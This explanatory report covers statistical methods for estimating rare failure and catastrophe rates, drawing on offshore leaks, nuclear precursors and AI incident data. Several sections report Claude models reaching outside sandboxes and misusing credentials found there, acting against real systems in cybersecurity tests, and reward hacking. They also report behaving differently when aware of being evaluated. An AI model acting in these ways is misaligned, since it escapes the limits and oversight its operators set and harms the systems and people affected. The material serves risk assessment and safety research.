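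These bounds apply to a kind of failure named in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. It starts from an estimator that Good published in 1953, which ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions reveal twelve kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%.

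Developers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They look at the results and decide whether to continue, so an ordinary bound has several chances to be wrong. Li and colleagues constructed a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The basic method requires test sessions drawn independently from the tasks that users will bring after release. An extension allows a different mix of tasks if the developer can correct for the difference. Neither version accounts for uses that did not exist during testing.

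### Adding prior information

Bayesian analysis combines the record with what an analyst believed beforehand. For event rates, the usual way to express that belief is a gamma distribution with two numbers, a and b. They work like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b units of exposure. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a ÷ b.
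2. Observe k events in exposure T. The Poisson model makes the probability of that result proportional to λᵏ e^(−λT).
3. Multiply the two, which gives λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b.
4. Read off the new mean, (a + k) ÷ (b + T), and any limits.

Analysts who want to add as little information as possible often use the Jeffreys prior. It sets a = 0.5 and b = 0, which adds half an event and no exposure. An informative prior uses larger numbers, taken from similar systems or from experts.

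Three hypothetical analysts study the five developers. The first uses the Jeffreys prior. The second, a pessimist, believes the rate is about 0.1 catastrophes per developer-year and gives this belief the weight of 10 developer-years. The third, an optimist, believes the rate is about 0.001 and gives this belief the weight of 1,000 developer-years. The last column shows what each would have concluded if three catastrophes had happened.

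| Prior | a | b | Mean before the record | Mean after 0 events in 15 developer-years | 95% upper limit after 0 events | Mean after 3 events in 15 developer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.033 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Pessimist | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Optimist | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |

After the clean record, the pessimist's estimate is still 40 times the optimist's. All three analysts used the same data and made no mistakes, so the difference comes entirely from their priors. The two estimates would come within a factor of two of each other only after 980 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 196 years with five developers.

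The Jeffreys prior has the same problem. With zero events, it gives a mean of 0.5 ÷ T, while a prior that gives every rate the same weight (a = 1, b = 0) gives 1 ÷ T, twice as high. People call both priors uninformative, but when the record has no events, the numerator (0.5 or 1) comes entirely from the prior.

A clean record is also weak evidence about which analyst had the better prior. The optimist's prior gave a 98.5% chance of no catastrophes in 15 developer-years, and the pessimist's gave 40%. Someone who initially gave the two priors equal weight should now give the optimist's about 71%.

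Events can reveal a bad prior much faster. Under the optimist's prior, the chance of three or more catastrophes in 15 developer-years was about 3 in a million. After three catastrophes, the optimist should discard the prior rather than report the 0.0039 in the table. Nuclear engineers check for this kind of conflict when they use industry-average failure rates for US power plants. *Generic Failure Data*, an appendix that adapts those rates, repeats a warning from Ma and colleagues to check that the average is consistent with a plant's own data before combining the two.

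According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, early estimates by insurers put the frequency of serious nuclear reactor incidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the same period put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. An early record without serious incidents could hardly have shown which estimate was closer, because the probability of a hundred reactor-years without one was 78% at the insurers' rate and 99.5% at the government's.

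### Clustered events

The plain Poisson interval is too narrow when events share a cause. Suppose a developer finds 30 runs in which an agent broke out of its test environment. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 20.2 to 42.8. But if they came from three faulty environments with ten breakouts in each, the developer has observed only three independent events. The interval for three is 0.62 to 8.77 environments, so the developer could expect anywhere from 6 to 88 such runs on average from repeating the same testing. Anthropic's seven runs are not all independent either, because four of them were repeats of one test.

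The analyst therefore has to count causes as well as runs. If all the faulty environments came from one supplier's bad template, even a count of three may be too high.

Clustering weakens clean records too. The 604 translation cases would correspond to 151 prompts if each of the four models received the same set. A prompt that defeats one model may well defeat the others. For groups of m cases with correlation ρ between them, a standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

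n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between the four models' failures is 0.5, the 604 cases are equivalent to about 242 independent cases, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2%. If the correlation is 1, they are equivalent to 151, and the bound is 2%, four times the published figure. The analyst can't estimate this correlation from a record without failures, so they have to assume it or estimate it from the unsuccessful first attempts.

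*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a method that doesn't require a complete prior. The analyst states a few limited beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs that the failure probability is below some bound. The result is cautious by design, so it suits safety decisions better than comparisons between products.

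Dependence is a particular problem when the three million unit-years come from counting copies of an AI system. A million copies running for a year add up to a million system-years, but they share the same weights and can share the same fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. If a flaw appears only under a condition that has not yet arisen, no copy will fail from it until that condition arises, and then many may fail together.

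### When a few events carry most of the harm

Even a well-estimated frequency can be a poor guide to risk. Suppose an AI service causes 1,000 small incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, and also has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. The small incidents cost $10 million a year. The catastrophe costs $100 million a year on average, or 91% of the total. A ten-year record would contain about 10,000 small incidents, and there is a 90% chance that it would contain no catastrophe. An analyst relying on a record without one could estimate the frequency of small incidents precisely and still underestimate the total expected loss by a factor of eleven. Halving the number of small incidents would show up in the record as a large improvement but reduce the expected loss by less than 5%.

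Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe such losses with a model from insurance called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t), the number of events up to time t, follows a Poisson distribution, and each Z is the loss from one event. The intervals and priors above apply only to N. The shape of Z's distribution matters a great deal, and estimating it needs separate evidence.

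In a simple version of the model, losses follow an exponential distribution. With an average loss of $10,000, the chance that an incident costs more than $1 million is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Under a power law, the share of incidents with a loss above x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1.5 and the same average loss, the chance is about 1 in 5,200. Such a power law is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme losses can account for much of the total. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this kind of modelling to AI and analyses how abrupt jumps in a system's behaviour could produce heavy-tailed outcomes.

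*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports signs that the tail of AI losses is growing, because the largest losses rose even as recorded incidents fell relative to usage. A prominent case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Such anecdotes cannot establish a distribution, but the concern is reasonable because companies are giving AI systems more consequential work. If the tail is heavy enough, insurers cannot protect themselves by selling more policies, since one loss can exceed the premiums from all of them.

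Counts of small incidents cannot be scaled up to estimate the frequency of catastrophes. An invented refund policy and an AI-assisted biological attack have different causes, so the frequency of the second is not a fixed multiple of the first. Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts cannot list all the events that need a frequency, because some catastrophes have never happened and nobody has imagined them. They call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. They propose having one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

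*R-BED* is stricter, allowing a figure for extreme losses only where the analyst can defend a distribution of losses. Otherwise, the evaluator describes a severe but plausible scenario and asks whether the organisation could withstand it, without assigning a probability. This avoids inventing a precise number, but it leaves a QRA without the frequency it needs for that scenario.

### What extreme-value methods can extrapolate

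One reply to the objection that records cannot be extended beyond what they contain is extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three known shapes, whatever the rest looks like. An analyst can fit that shape to the most extreme observations and extend it to rarer events.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for dangerous answers. For each query, they used the probability that the model gives such an answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses in every trial. From a small set of queries, they took the ten highest probabilities and fitted a line to them on a transformed scale. The line implies that −ln p, where p is the highest probability in a set of queries, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of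 queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces a dangerous answer with probability 0.0001, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.89 for the worst query in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

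The forecasts worked fairly well on Claude models from 2024. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. An underestimate gives a developer false reassurance, and across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

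The extrapolation depends on several conditions:

- The test queries must come from the same distribution as the queries after release.
- The test set must be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the limiting shape applies.
- Users must not adapt their queries to the model's defences, as real attackers do.
- The system must keep behaving in the same way over the extrapolated range, without the kind of abrupt jump that Perrier describes.

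Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a factor of a million.

Analysts can also fit a tail to recorded losses, but the result is extremely uncertain when the sample is small. Suppose a record contains 20 AI incidents that each cost more than $10,000, and a power law fits them with α = 1.25. The 95% interval for α runs from about 0.7 to 1.8. Across that range, the estimated frequency of billion-dollar losses varies by a factor of about 300,000, even if the power law is correct.

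Jones and colleagues could measure a probability for queries that had produced no harm, which is not possible with an incident database. A developer can take such measurements before release and use them to forecast how often a model will give instructions for making chlorine gas. Estimating how many people those instructions would injure requires separate evidence about who asks, what they do with the answer and what stops them.

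## Whether the record of past systems applies to the next one

A rate calculated from past events predicts future ones only if the next system resembles those in the record. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if an analyst could swap their labels without changing any prediction. Twenty new pumps of the same make, doing the same job, are exchangeable until someone learns that one of them runs hot. Years are exchangeable only if their order doesn't matter, so the assumption fails if the leak rate rises or falls over time.

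Risk assessors often assume exchangeability because they have no closer data. For example, they use North Sea leak rates for sites on land. A refinery's crews, weather and equipment differ from those offshore, and few people have checked how much this matters. *The Importance of Generic Failure Frequencies in RBI Technology* (Alvarado, 2014) describes one check, by the Italian insurance body INAIL, which compared several countries' generic frequencies with Italian experience. The Italian data broadly supported the British and American values. INAIL considered those values rather conservative and judged other sources too optimistic for use in Italy.

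### Leak rates that fell at different speeds

Bain's 2021 study calculated leak rates for 19 types of equipment from October 1992 to the end of 2019. The table compares the recent rates of six types with their averages over the whole period.

| Equipment | Average leak rate, 1992–2019 | 2010–2019, as a share of that average | 2015–2019, as a share of that average | Recent trend, in Bain's judgment |
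|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 3.25 × 10⁻³ per year | 30% | 34% | Level |
| Flanged joints | 3.91 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 44% | 48% | Level |
| Steel pipe | 3.10 × 10⁻⁵ per metre per year | 55% | 43% | Still falling |
| Flexible pipe | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ per metre per year | 70% | 105% | Rising significantly |
| Actuated valves | 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ per year | 78% | 90% | Rising |
| Turbines | 9.31 × 10⁻³ per year | 89% | 88% | Level |

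No single correction for progress would suit all six. Using the whole record instead of the last ten years makes the estimated leak rate 3.4 times as high for centrifugal pumps but hardly changes it for turbines. The rate for steel pipe fell from each five-year period to the next, so even a ten-year average is probably too high for next year.

Flexible pipe is the hardest case to judge. Its ten-year average combines five years at 36% of the long-run rate with five years at 105%. That rise is large, but it is based on few leaks, about four in the first five years and nearly twelve in the next five. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so one or two such changes among 19 types of equipment would be unsurprising. An assessor still has to decide whether to use the higher rate, but cannot settle that from the data.

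Whether a falling rate applies to a particular platform also depends on why it fell. In *Offshore release data*, Koutsoudaki, Bain and colleagues (2019) sorted British offshore leaks by cause to find out which years' data to use for an old platform under modern management. The table gives totals from their yearly counts of leaks that met the current reporting criteria.

| Cause | 1993–1997 | 2000–2004 | 2010–2014 | Fall from first period to last |
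|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure alone | 409 | 398 | 219 | 46% |
| Faulty or ignored procedures, without equipment or design failure | 182 | 152 | 69 | 62% |
| All leaks, including other and unknown causes | 984 | 830 | 448 | 54% |

Equipment failures barely declined until about 2003, while procedural leaks were already falling. Koutsoudaki and colleagues conclude that better management drove most of the improvement over the whole period, which can justify using recent data for the old platform. This reasoning is convincing for procedural leaks but less so for equipment failures, which caused about half of the leaks in the last period. The study doesn't show whether equipment failures fell because of better maintenance, which could also help an old platform, or because of newer equipment, which an old platform doesn't have.

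### Modification factors

One way to deal with such differences is to start from a generic rate and multiply it by factors for the site. The best-known version is the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 581 (API 581), which companies use to decide which equipment to inspect first. It calculates

failure frequency = generic frequency × damage factor × management factor.

The damage factor depends on the condition of the item, including its corrosion rate, its age and the quality of past inspections. The management factor applies to the whole site. Auditors score the site's management from 0 to 100, and a score of s gives a factor of

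10^(1 − 0.02s).

A site score of 50 leaves the generic rate unchanged, 100 divides it by ten and 0 multiplies it by ten. If a vessel has a generic frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a damage factor of 4 and a site score of 75, which gives a multiplier of 0.316, its adjusted frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 4 × 0.316 = 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

The damage factor has a physical basis, since engineers can calculate how much strength a wall loses as it thins. But it also depends on judgments about how often an inspection reveals the true damage. The evidence for the management factor is weaker. API 581 assumes that an average plant scores 50 and that a perfect score reduces risk tenfold. Neither assumption comes from a comparison of audit scores with leak rates.

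The offshore record supports the idea that management matters, but not the size of API 581's management factor. All the improvements on British platforms between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, whatever their cause, reduced the yearly number of leaks by a factor of 2.2. On API 581's scale, 17 extra points give the same reduction, and the best and worst sites differ by a factor of 100. Individual sites surely differ more than industry averages from different decades, but nobody has shown that they differ that much. The scale partly answers NEA's objection that good management is counted twice, because it gives an average plant no credit.

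### Hierarchical pooling

A hierarchical model estimates the differences between groups from the data instead of assuming them. Each group i has its own rate λᵢ, and all the rates come from a common distribution:

- kᵢ, the number of events in group i, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢTᵢ, where Tᵢ is the group's exposure.
- λᵢ follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b.

The analyst estimates a and b from all the groups together. If the groups' rates differ by more than chance would explain, the common distribution is wide. In a full Bayesian analysis, a and b also have prior distributions, so the result includes the uncertainty about their values.

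US nuclear engineers use this approach for pumps, valves and generators. They fit a distribution to the records of many plants, then update it for each plant with that plant's own failures, using the usual gamma-Poisson rule. Suppose the fitted distribution for one type of pump has a = 2 and b = 400 pump-years, an average of 0.005 failures per pump-year.

| Plant | Failures | Pump-years | Rate from its own record | Rate after pooling |
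|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 ÷ 500 = 0.004 |
| B | 6 | 400 | 0.015 | 8 ÷ 800 = 0.010 |
| C, newly built | – | 0 | None | 2 ÷ 400 = 0.005 |

Plant A's clean record is too short to justify a rate of zero, so its estimate stays close to the average. Plant B has four times the exposure, so its own record counts for half of its estimate. Plant C has no record, so the model gives it the average rate, with a 95% range from 0.0006 to 0.014. This range describes how much plants differ, so more years of data from the existing plants would make it more accurate but not necessarily narrower.

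Pooling still assumes exchangeability, but at the level of plants. The plants may have different rates, but the analyst must have no reason to expect the new plant to be better or worse than the others. If plant C has a new type of pump, the range may not apply to it. Similarly, a range based on earlier AI models may not apply to a newly released one, because its developer has usually changed it on purpose.

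### How much successive models differ

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models show how quickly a rate can become outdated. An AI agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 test scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 was already in use by July 2026 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, whereas leak rates for centrifugal pumps took nearly two decades to fall fivefold. A developer who used the Mythos 5 rate to predict the behaviour of Mythos 5.2 would have overestimated the rate by a factor of more than twelve.

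A second Anthropic test, called Siren, gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful, such as a password, just outside. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to Faisal, models from Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series then misused the material, in ways no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Counting every reach outside therefore gives a much higher rate for the newest models than counting only misuse.

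Anthropic also built simulations of the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers eight models. In the first simulation, the model had to find a hidden piece of text that it could reach only by going beyond the systems it was supposed to attack. In the second, the model could finish ordinary coding work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

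| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, first simulation | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column shows no steady trend that an analyst could extend to the next model. The second column mostly falls, but the correlation between the two columns is only 0.22, so a model's result in one simulation poorly predicts its result in the other.

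We can use these figures to test hierarchical pooling. We assume each model had 150 runs in the first simulation, the number Anthropic gives for the three models it discusses most. An analyst who treated all 1,200 runs as exchangeable would estimate a rate of 33%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 36%, but only two of the eight models have rates in that range. We then fit a hierarchical model, using a beta distribution instead of the gamma because these are probabilities per run. It gives a 95% range of about 3% to 79% for a ninth model, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but is nearly useless for planning.

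Even the wide range depends on the data already including the worst model, Mythos 5, which did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The other seven models alone give a predicted range of about 12% to 44% for another model, which would have been far too low for Mythos 5.

Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real use creates the same conditions. All the runs were simulations, and in every one with severe harm, the model believed at least part of the situation was fake.

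Newer models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the same share held in the 1,800-scenario test, and Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it was aware, its rate in the other scenarios would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57 = 5.4%, still far below 39%. If awareness shaped its behaviour in 95% of scenarios, the rate in the rest could be as high as 62%. Awareness could also make test behaviour worse, since models that think nothing is real may be more willing to do harm. The improvement is probably real, but these tests cannot show how much of it carries over to ordinary use.

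It is also unclear whether the improvement will last. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, although it suspects that training on boundaries helped. A developer who doesn't know what improved a model cannot check that the same cause is present in the next one. An offshore operator who knows that better tightening procedures reduced flange leaks can check that a new crew follows them.

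Siren also measures something like modification factors. Telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in and giving it six explicit rules reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. As multipliers, these are 0.32 and 0.04, an eightfold difference, so a factor measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

Incidents logged under one product name can also come from several models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the proportion of "Fable" incidents that come from each model can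 change with each version.

### Forecasts of incident counts

Some forecasters avoid the question of which model comes next by extrapolating the total number of incidents. One published forecast based on the AIID is for 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, which means annual growth of 43% to 62% over five years.

The forecasters fitted a Poisson regression, which assumes that the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. They allowed the growth rate to change around 2021, when the number of entries began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. A second model divides the total among types of risk, such as misuse and misinformation. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a 90% range.

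To check the method, the forecasters hid the counts for 2022 to 2024, predicted them from earlier years and compared the predictions with a simple extension of the recent average. Their model was much more accurate than this alternative in 2024, when incidents surged, but it was not more accurate every year. The test is weak because a forecast of growth will beat a flat line in any year with a surge, and because the forecasters used the errors from the same three years to adjust their uncertainty range. A fairer test would compare the model with a simple growth trend over years not used in the adjustment.

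Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict database entries rather than harm. If harm doubled and the probability of reporting it tripled, the forecast would correctly predict six times as many entries, although harm had only doubled.

The forecasters acknowledge that they predict only recorded incidents, and that one person compiled half of the reports. The AIID could use the forecasts to decide how many editors it needs, but a regulator deciding how many accidents to prepare for would first have to separate growth in harm from growth in reporting.

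### Causes that outlast a model

Incident rates by cause may stay valid longer than rates by model, because some causes lie in the people and equipment around the model. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems involved four different models but the same mistake, which was leaving internet access open in a test environment. Listing these incidents by model would obscure the repeated misconfiguration, because each model would have only one incident.

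An analyst can separate the causes by multiplying probabilities, as risk assessors do in an event tree. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 cybersecurity tests a year. One in 100 has an open internet connection by mistake, and one in 50 of those has no solution inside the test. That leaves 20 dangerous runs a year. If the model does something severely harmful in 82% of them, as Mythos 5 did in the simulation, the developer should expect about 16 harmful runs. At Mythos 5.1's rate of 33%, it should expect about seven. For a new model, the developer needs to remeasure only the last probability, which it can do in simulations before release. The estimate of dangerous runs can still draw on the records of every earlier model.

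The separation is imperfect because a model can affect the earlier steps too. A more capable model will solve some tests that its predecessor could not, so it will fail to find a solution in fewer runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by accidentally cutting off the machine it was supposed to attack. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it from stopping.

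Careless instructions are another cause that could persist, since the same people may give them to each new model. None of the prompts in the four incidents stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice from the company's system that prohibited access reduced this to 23%, and a clear prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. In Siren, removing text that gave the model broad authority, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of six models. Deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. Developers could count how often users give careless instructions to each model, though users may grant more authority as they come to trust the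 systems.

Shared training methods could also make different models fail in similar ways. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied another incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AI Security Institute test. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended, is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. None of its eight production models carried out a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that reward hacking can produce such behaviour,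 but it does not show how much it contributed to the real incidents.

A cause of failure can be equally common in two models and have very different consequences, so a stable rate of mild failures is not enough to predict serious ones. Anthropic searched the training of five models for mild cases of biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule and then argues its way around it. Near the end of training, such reasoning appeared in 2.0% to 2.7% of episodes for all five. Mythos 5 had the lowest share but was by far the most likely to do something severely harmful in the simulation. The models had trained on different tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

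To estimate rates by cause, analysts need records that include the cause. The offshore form had boxes for design, equipment, operation and procedure, and the cause was unknown for only about 4% of the leaks that Koutsoudaki and colleagues examined. The EU's code of practice asks developers for the root cause, but California's form is not required to ask for it, so the state's annual summaries may not show whether the model, the operator or a misconfigured test was at fault.

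## Near-miss logs and precursors of rare accidents

A record without a single serious accident may still contain many events that could have become one. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, and a precursor is an event that completes part of the path to a serious accident. Precursors are more common than the accidents they precede, so an analyst can count them and calculate

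accident frequency = precursor frequency × probability that a precursor goes on to an accident.

Suppose that 20 times a year, a company's AI agents obtain a password they should not have, and that one in 1,000 of these events leads to serious damage. The accident frequency is then 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 per year, or one accident every fifty years on average. If there are several kinds of precursor, the analyst adds up the products for each kind.

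For a rare accident, a log of precursors usually supplies only the first factor, the precursor frequency. The second factor, the probability that a precursor leads to an accident, has to be estimated from another source. Twenty events give the precursor frequency to within a factor of about 1.6. But if none of the 20 led to an accident, analysts can conclude only that the second factor is probably below 14%, a limit 140 times the true value in this example. If accidents were common enough to estimate the second factor by counting, analysts could skip the equation and divide the number of accidents by the exposure.

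### How the US nuclear regulator calculates the second factor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes the second factor from a computer model of each plant. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The program concerns core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events, and a contractor reads these reports, typically 100 to 200 a year. The contractor keeps those that meet at least one criterion, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. This screening removes about 85% of reports. An NRC analyst then looks for a quick reason to dismiss each remaining event, for example by showing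 that the risk is small even under pessimistic assumptions. For the rest, the analyst changes the plant model to match what happened and calculates the probability of core damage.

A simplified plant illustrates the calculation. When the grid fails, two diesel generators can supply electricity, a steam-driven pump can cool the core without it, and the crew may restore grid power in time. Suppose each generator fails 2% of the time, the pump fails 3% of the time and the crew is too slow 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage after a grid failure is

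0.02 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose the grid fails while one generator is broken, and everything else works. The analyst sets the broken generator's failure probability to 1 but keeps the other probabilities, because the equipment that worked this time might not have:

1 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁵.

This is the conditional core damage probability, the second factor in the precursor equation. If the generator was broken for three months and the grid never failed, the analyst also has to include the chance of a grid failure in that time. At 0.1 grid failures per year, the broken generator added

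0.1 × 0.25 × (6 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.2 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶

to the probability of core damage. NRC counts a broken or degraded system as a precursor if it added at least 10⁻⁶, so three months without the generator would count and one month would not.

For events that shut down a reactor, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the model gave a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

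### What the program has found

Minarick and Kukielka, two contract engineers, carried out the first study, which covered 1969 to 1979. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) summarized it for the boards that license reactors. From about 19,400 reports, the engineers selected 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. They estimated between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The estimate was controversial because it was much higher than earlier estimates. About half of it came from Three Mile Island, which the engineers counted as a precursor with a core-damage probability of 1. According to the preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

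US power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. The study's rates would predict 7 to 18 over that period. The reactors changed, however, so this record does not prove the study wrong. Purple expected that the modifications NRC had ordered after several of the events would remove about 85% of the risk. If they did, the expected number of accidents falls to between one and three, and a record of none is much less surprising.

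The table gives some of the precursors and the probabilities that NRC assigned to them.

| Date | Plant | What happened | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled emergency cooling | 0.4 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 0.001 |
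| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments failed and misled the operators about the water in a steam generator | 0.3 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | The plant had cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and possible faults in emergency cooling | 0.006 |
| July 2024 | South Texas 1 | The plant lost power from the grid | 0.000004 |

A few events dominate the total. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco together contribute 0.7 expected accidents, while the 31 other precursors from 1973 to 1979 that NRC classes as significant contribute about 0.26. Risk is also concentrated in recent data. NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors could therefore fall by half while the total risk stayed almost the same.

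The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the plant models. Although a fire caused the worst precursor in the table, most of NRC's models still do not include fires that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge that risk separately. The models did not cover earthquakes for every plant until the end of 2017. The reports also have gaps, since operators do not usually have to report the failure of one backup when others remain. Inspectors found one of the ten precursors of 2024 even though the operator had filed no report on it.

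The stuck valve at Davis-Besse shows that engineers can learn a lot from a precursor even if its probability is uncertain. Eighteen months later, a relief valve that stuck open was part of the accident at Three Mile Island. The program did not yet exist, but an engineer who understood the Davis-Besse event could have warned other plants without calculating its probability.

### Heinrich's ratio

An older approach uses a fixed ratio instead of a model. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that they could estimate the number of major accidents from the number of minor ones, and prevent major accidents by reducing minor ones. Manuele, a safety engineer, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich*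 (2011) that nobody had been able to find the case files behind the ratio.

The main problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker investigated BP's American refineries and found that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Workers mostly hurt themselves by slipping, falling or lifting, and preventing those injuries does little to stop a tank from overflowing. Small AI incidents are a poor guide to AI catastrophes for the same reason.

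The nuclear data show that a fixed ratio can be very wrong even when every precursor concerns the same kind of accident. Of the 169 precursors in the first study, one damaged a core. At that ratio, the expected number of accidents from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 would be 0.44. The plant models put it below 0.0031, because neither of the two most serious events had a core-damage probability as high as 10⁻³. Part of this 140-fold difference comes from safer reactors and a changed definition of a precursor, which a fixed ratio cannot account for.

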